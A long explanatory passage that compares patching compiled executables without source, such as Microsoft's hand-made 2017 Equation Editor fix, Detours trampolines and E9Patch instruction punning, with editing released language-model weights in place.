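# Patching Executables Without Source Code, and Editing Released Model Weights in Place

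## Executables and model weights as releases without source

An executable, or binary, is a program stored as a file of machine instructions and data that a processor can run. A build process makes it from source code, the text that programmers write. Model weights are the learned numbers of a neural network, stored as matrices in files, and a training process makes them from data. Developers publish both kinds of file, often without the source code or training data. Someone who wants to change how a published program or model behaves can try to get the missing material and make the file again, or can change the file directly. A direct change is called a patch if it is made to an executable and an edit if it is made to model weights.

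Researchers have compared model weights to machine code for about a decade, and it is easy to go on to compare weight edits to software patches. Whether the second comparison is sound depends on how each kind of file produces behaviour.

### What compilation keeps and what it discards

A compiler translates source code into instructions, an assembler encodes the instructions as bytes, and a linker joins the pieces into one file and fixes where each instruction sits relative to the others. The blog post *Editing binaries* shows the result for a C program of a few lines. The source contains the test `argc > 1`, where `argc` counts the words on the command line, including the program's own name. If the test succeeds, the program prints "got an arg"; otherwise it prints "no args". In the compiled file the test takes up thirteen bytes:

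| Address | Bytes | What the processor does |
|---|---|---|
| 0x100000ef6 | 81 7d f8 01 00 00 00 | compares the number stored 8 bytes below a reference address with 1 |
| 0x100000efd | 0f 8e 16 00 00 00 | if that number is 1 or less, jumps to 0x100000f19 |

The name `argc` has been replaced by a memory location. The jump contains a distance instead of a label. The processor adds this distance, hexadecimal 16 or 22 bytes, to the address of the following instruction, 0x100000f03, to reach the code for "no args" at 0x100000f19. Inserting another instruction between those two addresses would make the distance wrong. *From hack to elaborate technique* (Wenzl, Merzdovnik and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 67 publications on changing programs without their source, reports that in the worst case, adding or removing instructions means updating every branch target in the program.

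A compiled file also does not record whether four bytes hold a whole number, a fraction or part of an address. Many developers then strip the file, which deletes most of the names that compilation left in it. Nothing marks where one function ends and the next begins or, on processors whose instructions vary in length, where each instruction ends. Decoding the first row of the table one byte late, at 7d, gives a valid but different instruction, a conditional jump backwards.

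A disassembler, which turns bytes back into readable instructions, has to work out these boundaries. Other algorithms then group the instructions into functions and map the control flow, the order in which instructions run, including jumps and calls. According to a comparison that Wenzl and colleagues cite, disassembly works very well on the output of recent compilers, but detecting where functions start is still imperfect.

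Small changes are still possible. *Editing binaries* describes a complete patch that changes only one byte. Changing the 01 in the first row to 06 with a hex editor makes the program print "got an arg" only when the user supplies at least six arguments.

### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its first matrix, the embedding, gives each token a vector: hundreds of numbers in a small model, tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector, as it passes through the network, the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, first with an attention block and then with an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block:

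$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

(The formulas omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block.) After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

An attention block moves information between tokens using several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each one before it, forms a weighted sum of vectors computed from their streams, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the current token's stream. In "The capital of France is", a head can carry information about "France" to the position of "is", where the model produces the next word.

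An MLP block works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, give its standard form as $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The formula is easier to grasp one neuron at a time. Neuron $i$ owns one row of $W_1$ and one column of $W_2$. The network multiplies the row with the stream, entry by entry, sums the products and adds a bias. It then applies the function $\sigma$, which in the original design sets negative results to zero. The outcome is the neuron's activation $a_i$. The block's output is the sum of all the columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, plus the constant $b_2$:

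$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i\, w_i + b_2$$

In a toy example, the stream is (2, 0.5) and a neuron has the row (1, −1), no bias and the column (0, 3). The activation is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the neuron adds (0, 4.5) to the stream. If the stream is (0.5, 2) instead, the sum is −1.5, so the activation is zero and the neuron adds nothing. Changing the row therefore changes when the neuron is active, while changing the column changes what it adds.

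Newer models vary the design. Llama 3, from Meta, uses a gated block, in which two rows instead of one determine each activation. DeepSeek-V3 has many MLP blocks per layer and sends each token through a few of them. In both, a neuron still adds a fixed column scaled by its activation.

Two properties of this arrangement matter for editing a model. First, every block adds to the same stream, so the output of any component can influence every later one, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Second, far more neurons add to the stream than it has dimensions. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons could have added to the stream for every dimension it has.

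According to the superposition hypothesis, for which the evidence is mixed, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. If that is right, one neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts, and changing its weights disturbs all of them.

An executable with a thousand functions may run only ten of them on a given input. A typical neural network, however, does the same arithmetic on every pass, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy observed in the 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. Every matrix takes part in processing every token, except in designs like DeepSeek-V3's.

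### What a weights release leaves out

Developers usually release model weights with a technical report and the code needed to run the model, but seldom with what they would need to make the model again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term "open-weight" for releases that include the weights but neither the training code nor the datasets.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, compared the official documents for 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 stated how much training data the developers had used, but only five adequately explained how they had acquired it. None gave access to the training code or met the criterion for data that outsiders could replicate. All 14 releases in the open-source group did both, partly because Islam and Zaman considered those materials when sorting releases into groups.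 *Apertus 1.5* (2026) is a complete release. Its developers published the weights and training code under a permissive licence, and every dataset they used is public. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Even with a complete release, a model is harder to reproduce exactly than open-source software. Projects such as Debian have worked for years on reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical executable. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what determines a set of weights: the code, the data, the training settings, the random numbers drawn, the software versions and the hardware, down to the model of graphics chip. Publishing all the ingredients does not ensure that another training run will produce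 the same weights. Hatta cites a method that reproduced seven models exactly by recording and replaying the random choices, so the obstacle is practical, and for a large language model it is mostly the cost of retraining.

### Why change the file directly

The obvious reason to patch an executable is that the source is out of reach. Wenzl and colleagues mention build tools that no longer exist, components whose source belongs to another company, and vendors who have stopped giving support. But people with the source sometimes have reason to patch as well. *Editing binaries* tells of a startup that accidentally sent its users an unfinished internal version. The updater accepted only higher version numbers, so the engineers could not simply push the old version out again. They spent an hour rebuilding it under a new number, and by then about 2% of users had the bad version. Changing the version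 number inside the old executable would have taken a minute or so and held the damage to 0.06%. (The author adds that nobody should try this for the first time in an emergency.)

Like the startup, model developers often have the data and the code, but the build takes months. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes major model updates as costly, infrequent and hard to tailor to one customer, which leaves known safety faults in models that people are using. The paper's proposed "patch" is a short learned prefix that the operator puts in front of every input, leaving the weights unchanged.

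People outside the developer's company can also fine-tune the model, that is, continue its training on new examples. Executables have no real counterpart to this. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) records that at a 2024 meeting on openness in AI, some developers held that training is the equivalent of compilation, and others answered that a model can be retrained without its original dataset. Weights are indeed far easier to adapt without their "source" than an executable is. But fine-tuning doesn't guarantee precision, since it can change a great many weights at once and the examples provide little information about what should stay the same. According to *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025), editors instead want a change that takes little computation, carries over to relevant inputs, and leaves the answers to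 irrelevant ones alone.

### Where the comparison comes from

In *Software 2.0*, Karpathy describes the dataset and the network's architecture as the source code, and says training "compiles the dataset into the binary". He suggests fixing a network's mistakes by adding labelled examples and training again, not by patching the binary, and remarks that coding directly in weights "is kind of hard (I tried)". The security writer Bruce Schneier later used the same idea in the dispute over what counts as open source, arguing in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that for a neural network "the training data is the source code".

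The version of this comparison that interpretability researchers use dates from February 2021, when the online journal Distill published *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), an article on image-recognition networks. The article likens understanding a network to reverse engineering a large compiled program. The weights are the "compiled assembly instructions", and the neurons are roughly the registers or variables. Someone reverse engineering a program has to invent names for its variables, and the article proposes using computer-generated images of what excites each neuron as automatic variable names. The contribution notes credit Chris Olah with writing the text.

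Olah then made the comparison the subject of an essay of June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, which sets the two sides next to each other:

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Program binary | Parameters (weights) |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state, memory | Activations |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron or direction in activation space |

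Olah uses this table in an argument about how to read weights. A program can receive more possible inputs than anyone could try, but people can still understand programs because the code is a finite description of what happens on all of them. Weights are also a finite description. But an instruction means nothing until one knows what its variables stand for, so Olah concludes that the central task is to divide a network's activations into parts that make sense separately. This is easier in programs, where most bytes in memory represent a single thing, than in networks, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah says a program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but one whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables would be "terrifying".

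The essay does not discuss repair, but other writers have. The undated personal essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* acknowledges that nobody can write weights by hand, then describes changing a stored fact in place as programming without retraining, "the way a binary gets patched without recompiling".

*Exploring Direct Tensor Manipulation in Language Models*, a November 2025 post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, introduces Tensor Slayer, a tool that treats weights as binary data to modify directly, as a systems programmer might patch an executable. The author gave a larger language model the architecture of the small model Qwen-0.6B, with summary statistics for each matrix, and asked for improvements. The larger model proposed 44 changes, most of which multiply an entire matrix by a factor between 1.02 and 1.05. Qwen-0.6B's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems,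 went from 5% to 25%.

That would be remarkable, but the post gives too little evidence for it. It includes no control, such as random factors of the same size, and no second benchmark. Some of the changes can hardly have any effect. Multiplying the output matrix by 1.03 multiplies every token's score by 1.03, so the highest-scoring token stays the same. Another 18 changes multiply by 1.02 the matrices that compute queries, the vectors that a head uses to decide which tokens to draw on. Judging by the matrix names in the post, the model belongs to the Qwen3 family, which then rescales each query to a standard size, so the factor cancels. The procedure is also not much like patching, since an executable would not run if every byte were raised by 2%.

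Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, tested a related idea more carefully. They deliberately damaged five language models and had another language model inspect each one and choose repairs from a fixed list of numerical operations. Under one kind of damage, the repairs raised the average score from 24.89% to 71.25%, but a fixed script using the same operations reached the same score, so the inspection added nothing. On undamaged models, similar scripted changes produced small gains or small losses. The operations differ from Tensor Slayer's, so these results don't directly refute it, but they make a fivefold gain from untargeted changes to an undamaged model harder to believe.

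Reverse engineering may well be alike for executables and model weights, but it does not follow that repair is, so each claim needs its own argument. A programmer who has understood the thirteen bytes above knows what changing one of them will do. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers who have identified a mechanism inside a network, and confirmed its causal role by experiment, still cannot count on being able to control the network's behaviour. One reason they give is the hydra effect, in which other components compensate for the altered one.

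### Three demands on an edit

Researchers judge an edit by three criteria. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) illustrates them with a model whose information about Mexico is out of date. Success on the target, which other papers call reliability or efficacy, means that the edited model answers "Who is the president of Mexico?" with "Claudia Sheinbaum". Generalisation means that it gives the same name when asked "Who currently leads Mexico?" Locality means that its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

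An edit turns a model $f$ into a model $f^*$ that should give a new answer $y^*$. The edit's scope is the set of inputs on which the output is meant to change. Success requires $f^*(x) = y^*$ for the prompt $x$ that the editor used, and generalisation requires $f^*(x') = y^*$ for other prompts $x'$ within the scope. Locality requires $f^*(u) = f(u)$ for every prompt $u$ outside it. Researchers report each as an average over a list of test prompts. Locality is judged against the old model's answer even when that answer was wrong, so an edit that also corrects an unrelated mistake would score lower. The number of weights changed doesn't determine locality, since changing one column can spoil thousands of answers and changing a million weights can leave nearly all of them unchanged.

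Each demand is easy to meet on its own. A model that answers "Claudia Sheinbaum" to every question scores perfectly on success and generalisation, and an unedited model scores perfectly on locality.

Papers also differ in how strictly they apply the terms. *ALOE* (2026), an editing method, defines generalisation as the model giving exactly the right answer to rephrased questions. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) describes it more broadly, as applying the new knowledge to inputs related to the edit. The broader definition might also cover a question about where the president of Mexico was born, so an edit that generalises under *ALOE*'s definition could still fail under this one.

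The one-byte patch to the C program meets similar requirements, and its scope is exact. It changes the output only when the user supplies one to five arguments. Anyone can derive this from the comparison instruction without running the program.

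## Overwriting instructions in place: the Equation Editor patch

The one-byte patch to the C program changed a constant in a comparison. Reversing a condition also takes one byte, because in Intel's *Instruction Set Reference*, jumps for opposite conditions have codes that differ by one. For example, 7e jumps if one number is less than or equal to another, and 7f jumps if it is greater. The longer jump in the C program follows the same pattern, so changing its first two bytes from 0f 8e to 0f 8f makes the program print "got an arg" when the user supplies no arguments, and "no args" when there are some.

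Patchers can also remove an instruction without closing the gap. On Intel-type processors, the byte 90 is an instruction that does nothing, called a no-operation. *Editing binaries* writes 90 over both jumps in the C program, eleven bytes in all. The program then runs both branches and prints "got an arg" followed by "no args", whatever the user types.

A patch can disable a longer stretch of code with a single jump past it. Raymond Chen describes such a patch, which he wrote for Windows 95, in Microsoft's *Behind the scenes on how Windows 95 application compatibility patched broken programs* (2025). A sound card driver had a logging function that corrupted the processor's registers, its few built-in storage slots. Chen's patch replaced the bytes ff 76 with eb 15, a jump 21 bytes forward, past the harmful instructions. This also stopped the driver from logging, but only developers ever saw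 those messages. The patch record lists the old bytes next to the new ones, so a mismatch would mean that the driver was not the expected version.

### Why patchers avoid inserting bytes

These overwrites all leave the program the same length. New logic usually needs more instructions, and inserting them moves everything that follows to a higher address. Suppose someone inserts five bytes into the C program at 0x100000f03, just after the conditional jump. The code for "no args" moves from 0x100000f19 to 0x100000f1e, but the jump still goes 22 bytes forward, to 0x100000f19. That address now holds the instruction that ends the "got an arg" branch by jumping to the end of the function, so the program prints nothing when run without arguments.

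The repair here is to raise the distance from 22 to 27. A large program has thousands of such references, and some are hard to find. In *Rewriting*, a lecture for a university course on binary analysis, Cha points out that some jumps go to an address that the program computes while it runs. Other addresses sit among the data, for example in the tables that a program uses to choose between many cases. A tool that moves code has to correct every address and leave alone every number that only looks like one. Cha reports that a test of three major tools on 14,688 executables found more than a billion errors of this kind. Such errors don't always crash the program, so they can go unnoticed.

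Most patchers therefore leave the existing code and data where they are. *SCRIBE* (Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2026), a tool for patching executables, rules out moving any function or data object that the patch does not change. *Match & Mend* (2025), a patching system for ARM processors, preserves the distances between instructions. A patcher can then either insert a jump to new code elsewhere or fit the new instructions into the bytes that the old ones occupied. Microsoft took the second approach in 2017 to fix Equation Editor, which had been built 17 years earlier.

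### The flaw and the evidence of a manual patch

Equation Editor was a small program for typing formulas into Microsoft Office documents. Another company, Design Science, built it, according to Microsoft's *Error when editing an equation in Office*. In 2017 Denis Selianin of the security company Embedi found that a document could take control of the program through a font name. The program copied the name into a buffer, a fixed-size area of memory, without checking that it would fit. A name that was too long overwrote the memory after the buffer, including the return address, where the processor continues when the current function ends. An attacker could therefore choose what the processor did next. CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft Office Equation Editor stack buffer overflow* (2017) warned that an attacker who persuaded a user to open such a document might be able to run any code with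 that user's privileges.

Microsoft released a fix on 14 November 2017 but declined to comment on how it had made it, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Manually Patched Office Component*. The public account comes from 0patch, a service that writes and distributes patches for other companies' programs. Three days after the release, *Did Microsoft Just Manually Patch Their Equation Editor Executable?* (Kolsek, 2017) compared the old and new files function by function. Five functions had changed, but every function that the comparison matched, changed or not, was at the same address as before.

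This is strong evidence that nobody had rebuilt the program from source. The file is more than 500 kilobytes long, and the fix changed the amount of code in several functions. Recompiling the program would have packed the functions differently and moved the later ones. Kolsek concluded that someone had overwritten the instructions by hand, within the space they already occupied.

Microsoft's reasons for patching the executable directly are less clear. Several readers of Kolsek's post guessed that the source was lost, although one reported that Office 2007 had contained a build from 2005. Another reader, who claimed to have made many such patches as a Microsoft engineer, said that newer compilers can introduce changes of their own, and that the company would have to recreate the full set of tests before releasing a rebuilt program to millions of people.

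### A new parameter and its two callers

One of the five functions copied characters one at a time into a buffer and stopped only at the end of the text. The new version takes the length of the buffer as an additional parameter and also stops when the buffer is full. It then writes a zero byte to mark the end of the text. Even with these additions, the new version is 14 bytes shorter. The patcher filled the gap before the next function with the byte cc.

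A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, counted 58 bytes of code before the patch and 44 after. According to the commenter, the old code was longer because it saved and restored three registers it never used, kept all its variables in memory, and used long jumps where short ones would have worked. The commenter then wrote a 30-byte version. The compiler's age explains only part of the waste, since another commenter compiled equivalent C code with two compilers current in 2017 and got 47 and 49 bytes.

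A function that expects a length must receive one from every caller, and in Equation Editor there were two. In this program a caller passes a parameter by pushing it onto the stack, the region of memory that holds parameters, local variables and return addresses. Pushing a 32-bit number takes five bytes, one for the operation and four for the number. The patcher had to find five bytes for this in each caller without changing what the rest of the caller did.

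The caller at address 43B418 has to pass a length of 256. It had been keeping an intermediate value in a variable on the stack. The patcher put the value in a register instead, which freed enough bytes of code for the instruction that pushes the length. The function still reserves 268 bytes of stack, although it now needs only 264. Kolsek counts those four unused bytes as further evidence that the patch was made by hand, because a compiler would have stopped reserving them.

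The caller at 4181FA has to pass a length of 500, and Kolsek could not see at first where the patcher had found room for the push instruction that does this. The block of code ended in a superfluous jump, which Kolsek suspects was left over from an earlier manual patch. The patcher moved the rest of the block down five bytes, over the jump, and put the push at the top. If an instruction in the moved code calls a function elsewhere by relative distance, the patcher also has to correct that distance by five, because the instruction is now five bytes later.

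### Slower copies to make room for a check

The remaining two functions copied text into buffers that appear to hold 32 bytes each. The patcher put a length check in front of six of these copies. The register ecx holds the number of bytes to copy, and in the usual encoding the check looks like this:

| Instruction | Bytes | What the processor does |
|---|---|---|
| cmp ecx, 21h | 83 f9 21 | compares the number of bytes to copy with 33 |
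| jb | 72 05 | if the number is below 33, skips the next five bytes |
| mov ecx, 20h | b9 20 00 00 00 | otherwise sets the number to 32 |

These take up ten bytes, which matches 0patch's figure for the extra space the added code needed. The patcher freed that space by making the copying code shorter but slower. The compiler's instructions copied four bytes at a time and then copied any remaining bytes singly. Copying every byte singly gives the same result with fewer instructions, and Kolsek estimates that it takes perhaps a nanosecond or two longer. The saving also made room for writing a zero byte after the shortened text. In the copy that Kolsek examines, one byte was left over, and the patcher filled it with a no-operation instruction.

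Comparing the files showed every changed byte, but not which change fixed Embedi's flaw. Kolsek at first believed that the new length parameter was the fix and that the six checks guarded against other attacks. A few days later Embedi published its exploit, a document that makes Equation Editor start the Windows calculator. 0patch ran it with a debugger attached and found that it went through one of the two functions with added checks, where the first check stopped it. Kolsek corrected the post and now thinks that Microsoft added the other five checks and the length parameter as a precaution.

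The patcher also altered the file's header, which describes the program to Windows. The new version number and date both give 14 August 2017, ten days after Microsoft acknowledged Embedi's report, though a date entered by hand may not be accurate. The patcher also set a single bit in the header that lets Windows load the program at an unpredictable address. Embedi's exploit relied on a particular instruction being at a fixed address, so this bit alone would have defeated it. Although much smaller than any of the length checks, this change makes every remaining flaw of this type harder to exploit.

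### How much work a small change takes

All the changes to the code prevent a copy from exceeding its buffer. In source code, the programmer would add a parameter or a comparison, and the compiler would make room for it. Here, adding the parameter alone required changes to three functions, and each gained space in a different way. 0patch adds that in some programs the compiler may have packed the code so tightly that a patch of this kind would take an unacceptable amount of effort.

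People disagree about how rare the skill is. One commenter on Hacker News thought a decent programmer could learn to patch a handful of instructions in a week or less. Dai and colleagues got less encouraging results when they asked 18 participants with varied backgrounds to fix security flaws in executables. The participants succeeded in 3.7% of attempts without SCRIBE, a tool that lets people write the change in C and then fits it into the program. With SCRIBE, they succeeded every time. Three language models from 2025, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also succeeded every time with SCRIBE and never without it, though newer models may need less help.

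### Eight more flaws

Before Embedi published its exploit, 0patch tried to build one from the little that was public and made a Word document with a very long font name that crashed Equation Editor. The document still crashed it after Microsoft's update. Kolsek (2018) explains that the patched program cut the name to 256 bytes, but a later function copied the result into a 32-byte buffer, leaving 224 bytes to overwrite other memory. Kolsek's colleague Luka Treiber turned the crash into a working exploit, even though the program now loaded at unpredictable addresses.

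Microsoft had already inserted a comparison with 33 in six places, and the fix was to insert it in a seventh. 0patch reported the flaw to Microsoft on 24 November 2017 and included a copy of Equation Editor that it had patched by hand. Microsoft replied in December that it had received many reports of the flaw, and Kolsek puts the number at seven.

By January 2018, researchers had reported eight new flaws in the program since the manual patch, including this one. Microsoft removed Equation Editor from Office in its update of 9 January rather than patch it by hand again. Its support page, *Equation Editor*, gives the reason as "security issues with its implementation". In *Micropatching Brings The Abandoned Equation Editor Back To Life*, Kolsek (2018) argues that Microsoft gave up because it had eight flaws to fix and every direct patch might need a new trick for saving space. Kolsek had an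 interest in saying so, since 0patch was offering its own patches for the abandoned program and its method puts the added code elsewhere, but the explanation fits the sequence of events. Office users could still see their old equations, but to edit them they needed a separate program, MathType, which cost $97.

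## Redirecting execution to added code

Microsoft's patcher had to fit every new instruction in Equation Editor into bytes previously occupied by old ones. A patcher can instead put the new instructions elsewhere and overwrite only enough of the original code to hold a jump to them.

### A jump out and a jump back

On Intel-type processors, the standard jump takes five bytes. The first is e9, followed by a four-byte distance stored lowest byte first. The jump can reach code about two gigabytes away in either direction. The comparison in the small C program is seven bytes long, so a jump fits over it.

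Suppose a patcher wants 20 bytes of new code to run just before that comparison, and has added space for it to the program at address 0x100002000. The patcher copies the comparison to the end of the new code and writes a jump after it that leads back to the next original instruction. Then the patcher overwrites the old comparison with a jump to the new code and fills the two spare bytes with no-operations:

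| Address | Bytes | What the processor does |
|---|---|---|
| 0x100000ef6 | e9 05 11 00 00 | jumps 4,357 bytes forward, to 0x100002000 |
| 0x100000efb | 90 90 | never gets here |
| 0x100002000 | 20 bytes | runs the new code |
| 0x100002014 | 81 7d f8 01 00 00 00 | runs the displaced comparison |
| 0x10000201b | e9 dd ee ff ff | jumps 4,387 bytes back, to 0x100000efd |

The added code, from 0x100002000 onwards, is a trampoline. The copied comparison comes last because it sets the processor's flags, which the new code would probably change. These flags are single-bit results that the conditional jump at 0x100000efd reads. The new code must also restore any register that the original program still needs. The comparison works unchanged at its new address, but an instruction that contains a distance, such as the conditional jump, would need that distance recalculated. A patcher who wants to replace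 the old instruction leaves out the copy. The new code can also start with a test so that it acts only in some cases, much as an editor can add a path to a neural network that is active only on some inputs.

Hunt and Brubacher (1999), in *Detours*, describe a Microsoft library that redirects calls to Windows functions while a program is running. They present it as an extension of code patching, which they consider as old as digital computing and which programmers once found more practical than recompiling. The library copies whole instructions from the start of a function until it has at least five bytes, and it fails if the function is shorter than that. Hunt and Brubacher use "trampoline" only for the copied instructions and the jump back to the original function, and keep the new code in a separate "detour function". The new code can therefore call the original function at any point or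 not at all, which they believed no earlier package allowed. On a 200 MHz processor, the redirection added less than 400 nanoseconds to a call.

SCRIBE, which lets people write patches in C, uses the same jump for whole functions. If the recompiled function is too big for its old place, SCRIBE puts it in unused padding or in a new part of the file and leaves a jump at the old address. Pointers, which store the function's old address, therefore still work, and SCRIBE doesn't have to find them. Dai and colleagues fixed 13 of 14 known security flaws in two collections of GNU utilities this way.

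### Functions with room for a patch

Changing a program while it runs carries an extra risk, because one of its threads (sequences of instructions that run side by side) may have paused partway through the five bytes the patcher is about to overwrite. When that thread resumes, it will execute the middle of the new jump as an instruction. Hunt and Brubacher leave it to the programmer to make sure no other thread is running. According to Microsoft's *Why do Windows functions all begin with a pointless MOV EDI, EDI* (2011), even suspending all the threads is not enough, because another program can start a new one in the meantime.

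Windows avoids the problem by having the compiler prepare for patches. In 32-bit Windows, functions begin with a two-byte instruction that copies a register to itself, and five unused bytes come just before it. To hotpatch a function (replace it without restarting the program), the system writes a long jump to the new version into the five unused bytes and replaces the two-byte instruction with a short jump back to them. Because the two bytes form a single instruction, a thread can't pause between them, as it could if they were two one-byte no-operations.

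Functions in 64-bit Windows no longer begin with the pointless two-byte instruction. Microsoft's *Why don’t Windows functions begin with a pointless MOV EDI,EDI instruction* (2022) explains that the first instruction of a 64-bit function is nearly always at least two bytes long, and the compiler can ensure this in the remaining cases. The short jump then overwrites a useful instruction, but this is harmless because a hotpatch replaces the whole function and never calls the old one.

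The compiler must also ensure that no jump inside the function leads back to its first instruction, according to Microsoft's documentation. Otherwise a loop in the old version could enter the new one. The linker adds the unused bytes, by default five on 32-bit systems and six on 64-bit ones. Even a prepared function can run out of room. A reader of the 2022 article reported that a recent hotpatch had left a file-opening function in Windows 11 without five free bytes in front of it. Hotpatching can't deliver fixes that change data structures or the way processes communicate.

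### When the instruction is shorter than the jump

In functions that weren't prepared for patching, many instructions are shorter than a five-byte jump. *Binary Rewriting without Control Flow Recovery*, by Duck, Gao and Roychoudhury, gives an example in which a mov instruction (48 89 03) copies a register to memory and an add instruction (48 83 c0 20) then adds 32 to the same register. The mov is three bytes long, so replacing it with a five-byte jump would also overwrite the first two bytes of the add.

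The patcher could move both instructions to the trampoline, as Detours would. This is safe only if nothing else in the program jumps to the add. Such a jump would land on the fourth byte of the new jump, and the processor would run whatever instruction the bytes starting there formed.

Another option is the breakpoint, a one-byte instruction (cc) that fits anywhere. The processor interrupts the program when it reaches the breakpoint, and a separate routine runs the new code. Debuggers work this way, but the interruption can slow a program by orders of magnitude.

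Duck and colleagues built a tool, E9Patch, that writes a jump whose last two bytes are the add's first two. The seven bytes become:

e9 XX XX 48 83 c0 20

A processor that starts at the first byte reads e9 XX XX 48 83, a complete jump. If it starts at the fourth byte, it reads 48 83 c0 20, the same add as before. The trampoline runs the added code, then the mov, and returns to the add. An earlier tool had applied this technique, called instruction punning, to running programs.

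But E9Patch can choose only the two bytes marked XX. Because the lowest byte comes first, the distance is 8348XXXX in hexadecimal, which leaves 65,536 possibilities, all in one stretch of memory. The leading 8 makes the number negative, so the trampoline has to be about 2.09 billion bytes before the jump. A program built to load at a fixed address often starts only about four million bytes into memory, so there is no memory that far back and this jump won't work.

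### Padding and eviction

Instructions can carry prefix bytes, some of which have no effect on a jump. Each prefix that E9Patch puts in front of e9 moves the distance one byte to the right, so that it takes in one more byte of the add:

| Bytes | Distance | Choices | Position of the trampoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| e9 XX XX 48 83 c0 20 | 8348XXXX | 65,536 | about 2.09 billion bytes back |
| 48 e9 XX 48 83 c0 20 | c08348XX | 256 | about 1.07 billion bytes back |
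| 48 26 e9 48 83 c0 20 | 20c08348 | 1 | about 549 million bytes forward |

Only the last row can work in a program that loads low in memory, and only if its one address is free. A three-byte instruction allows two such attempts, and a one-byte instruction allows none.

If padding fails, E9Patch can evict the add by replacing it with a jump to another small trampoline, which performs the addition and returns. The program behaves as before, but the bytes after the mov are now e9 YY, where YY is the lowest byte of the new jump's distance. The mov's jump becomes e9 XX XX e9 YY, with the distance YYe9XXXX. E9Patch has some freedom in choosing YY, and any value below 80 sends the jump forward.

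The last resort is to evict an instruction further away. A short jump takes only two bytes, but it reaches at most 127 bytes forward or 128 back. In the example, an exclusive-or instruction, 48 31 c1, follows the add, and an instruction starting 83 7b fc 4d follows that. E9Patch changes the start of the mov to eb 07, a short jump to the third byte of the exclusive-or, and changes the exclusive-or to e9 YY e9. Those three bytes are now part of two overlapping jumps:

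- From the first byte, the processor reads e9 YY e9 83 7b and goes to a trampoline that performs the exclusive-or.
- From the third byte, it reads e9 83 7b fc 4d and goes to the trampoline with the new code.

If instructions average four bytes, about 64 of them lie within reach of a short jump, so one is likely to suit.

Duck and colleagues used this method to repair a real flaw in an archive-reading program, which kept using memory after releasing it. The developers' fix in the source code included a statement that sets a marker to 1. In the executable, the instruction to patch was only two bytes long, and every other method failed. E9Patch replaced it with a short jump into a four-byte instruction 112 bytes away, where it made room for two overlapping jumps. The repair changed five bytes of the original code. Duck and colleagues call the result "essentially spaghetti code", but any jump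 in the original program still leads to the correct code.

Each overlapping jump depends on the bytes after it, so when E9Patch patches many instructions, it starts at the highest address and works down, locking every byte that a finished jump relies on.

### How often E9Patch succeeds

In an evaluation published in 2020, Duck and colleagues patched 28 programs from a standard benchmark collection. In one test they patched every jump instruction, and in another they patched every instruction that might write to the heap, the memory that a program requests while running. They built the programs to load at fixed addresses, which makes patching harder. The trampolines only ran the displaced instruction and returned, so the extra running time came from the redirection alone.

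| Average over the programs | Jump instructions | Heap writes |
|---|---|---|
| Patched with ordinary or overlapping jumps | 72.79% | 81.63% |
| Added by padding | 13.95% | 15.68% |
| Added by evicting the next instruction | 3.73% | 0.60% |
| Added by evicting another neighbour | 9.48% | 2.09% |
| Patched in all | 99.94% | 99.99% |
| Extra running time | 110.81% | 64.71% |

A program with all its jumps patched takes more than twice as long to run. A repair like the one to the archive reader slows a program far less, because the processor makes the detour only when it reaches the few patched instructions.

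E9Patch also handled Google's Chrome browser, which has 3.8 million jump instructions. Chrome can load high in memory, so trampolines can be placed before or after the code. The basic methods alone covered 93.20% of its jumps.

The surrounding bytes determine where each trampoline goes, so the trampolines are scattered over a huge range of addresses. With all jumps patched, storing each nearly empty stretch of memory separately would have made the benchmark files more than 20 times larger. E9Patch instead merges stretches whose trampolines don't overlap, stores the result once and has the program load it at several addresses. This reduced average file growth to 57% when patching jumps and 31% when patching heap writes.

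### Recovering the control flow

E9Patch does all this to keep every other instruction in place. Many other rewriting tools move the code, which lets them insert new instructions inline and avoid the two jumps. Duck and colleagues cite three such tools with overheads of 60% to 70% for comparable tasks. But moving code requires knowing where every jump in the program can go.

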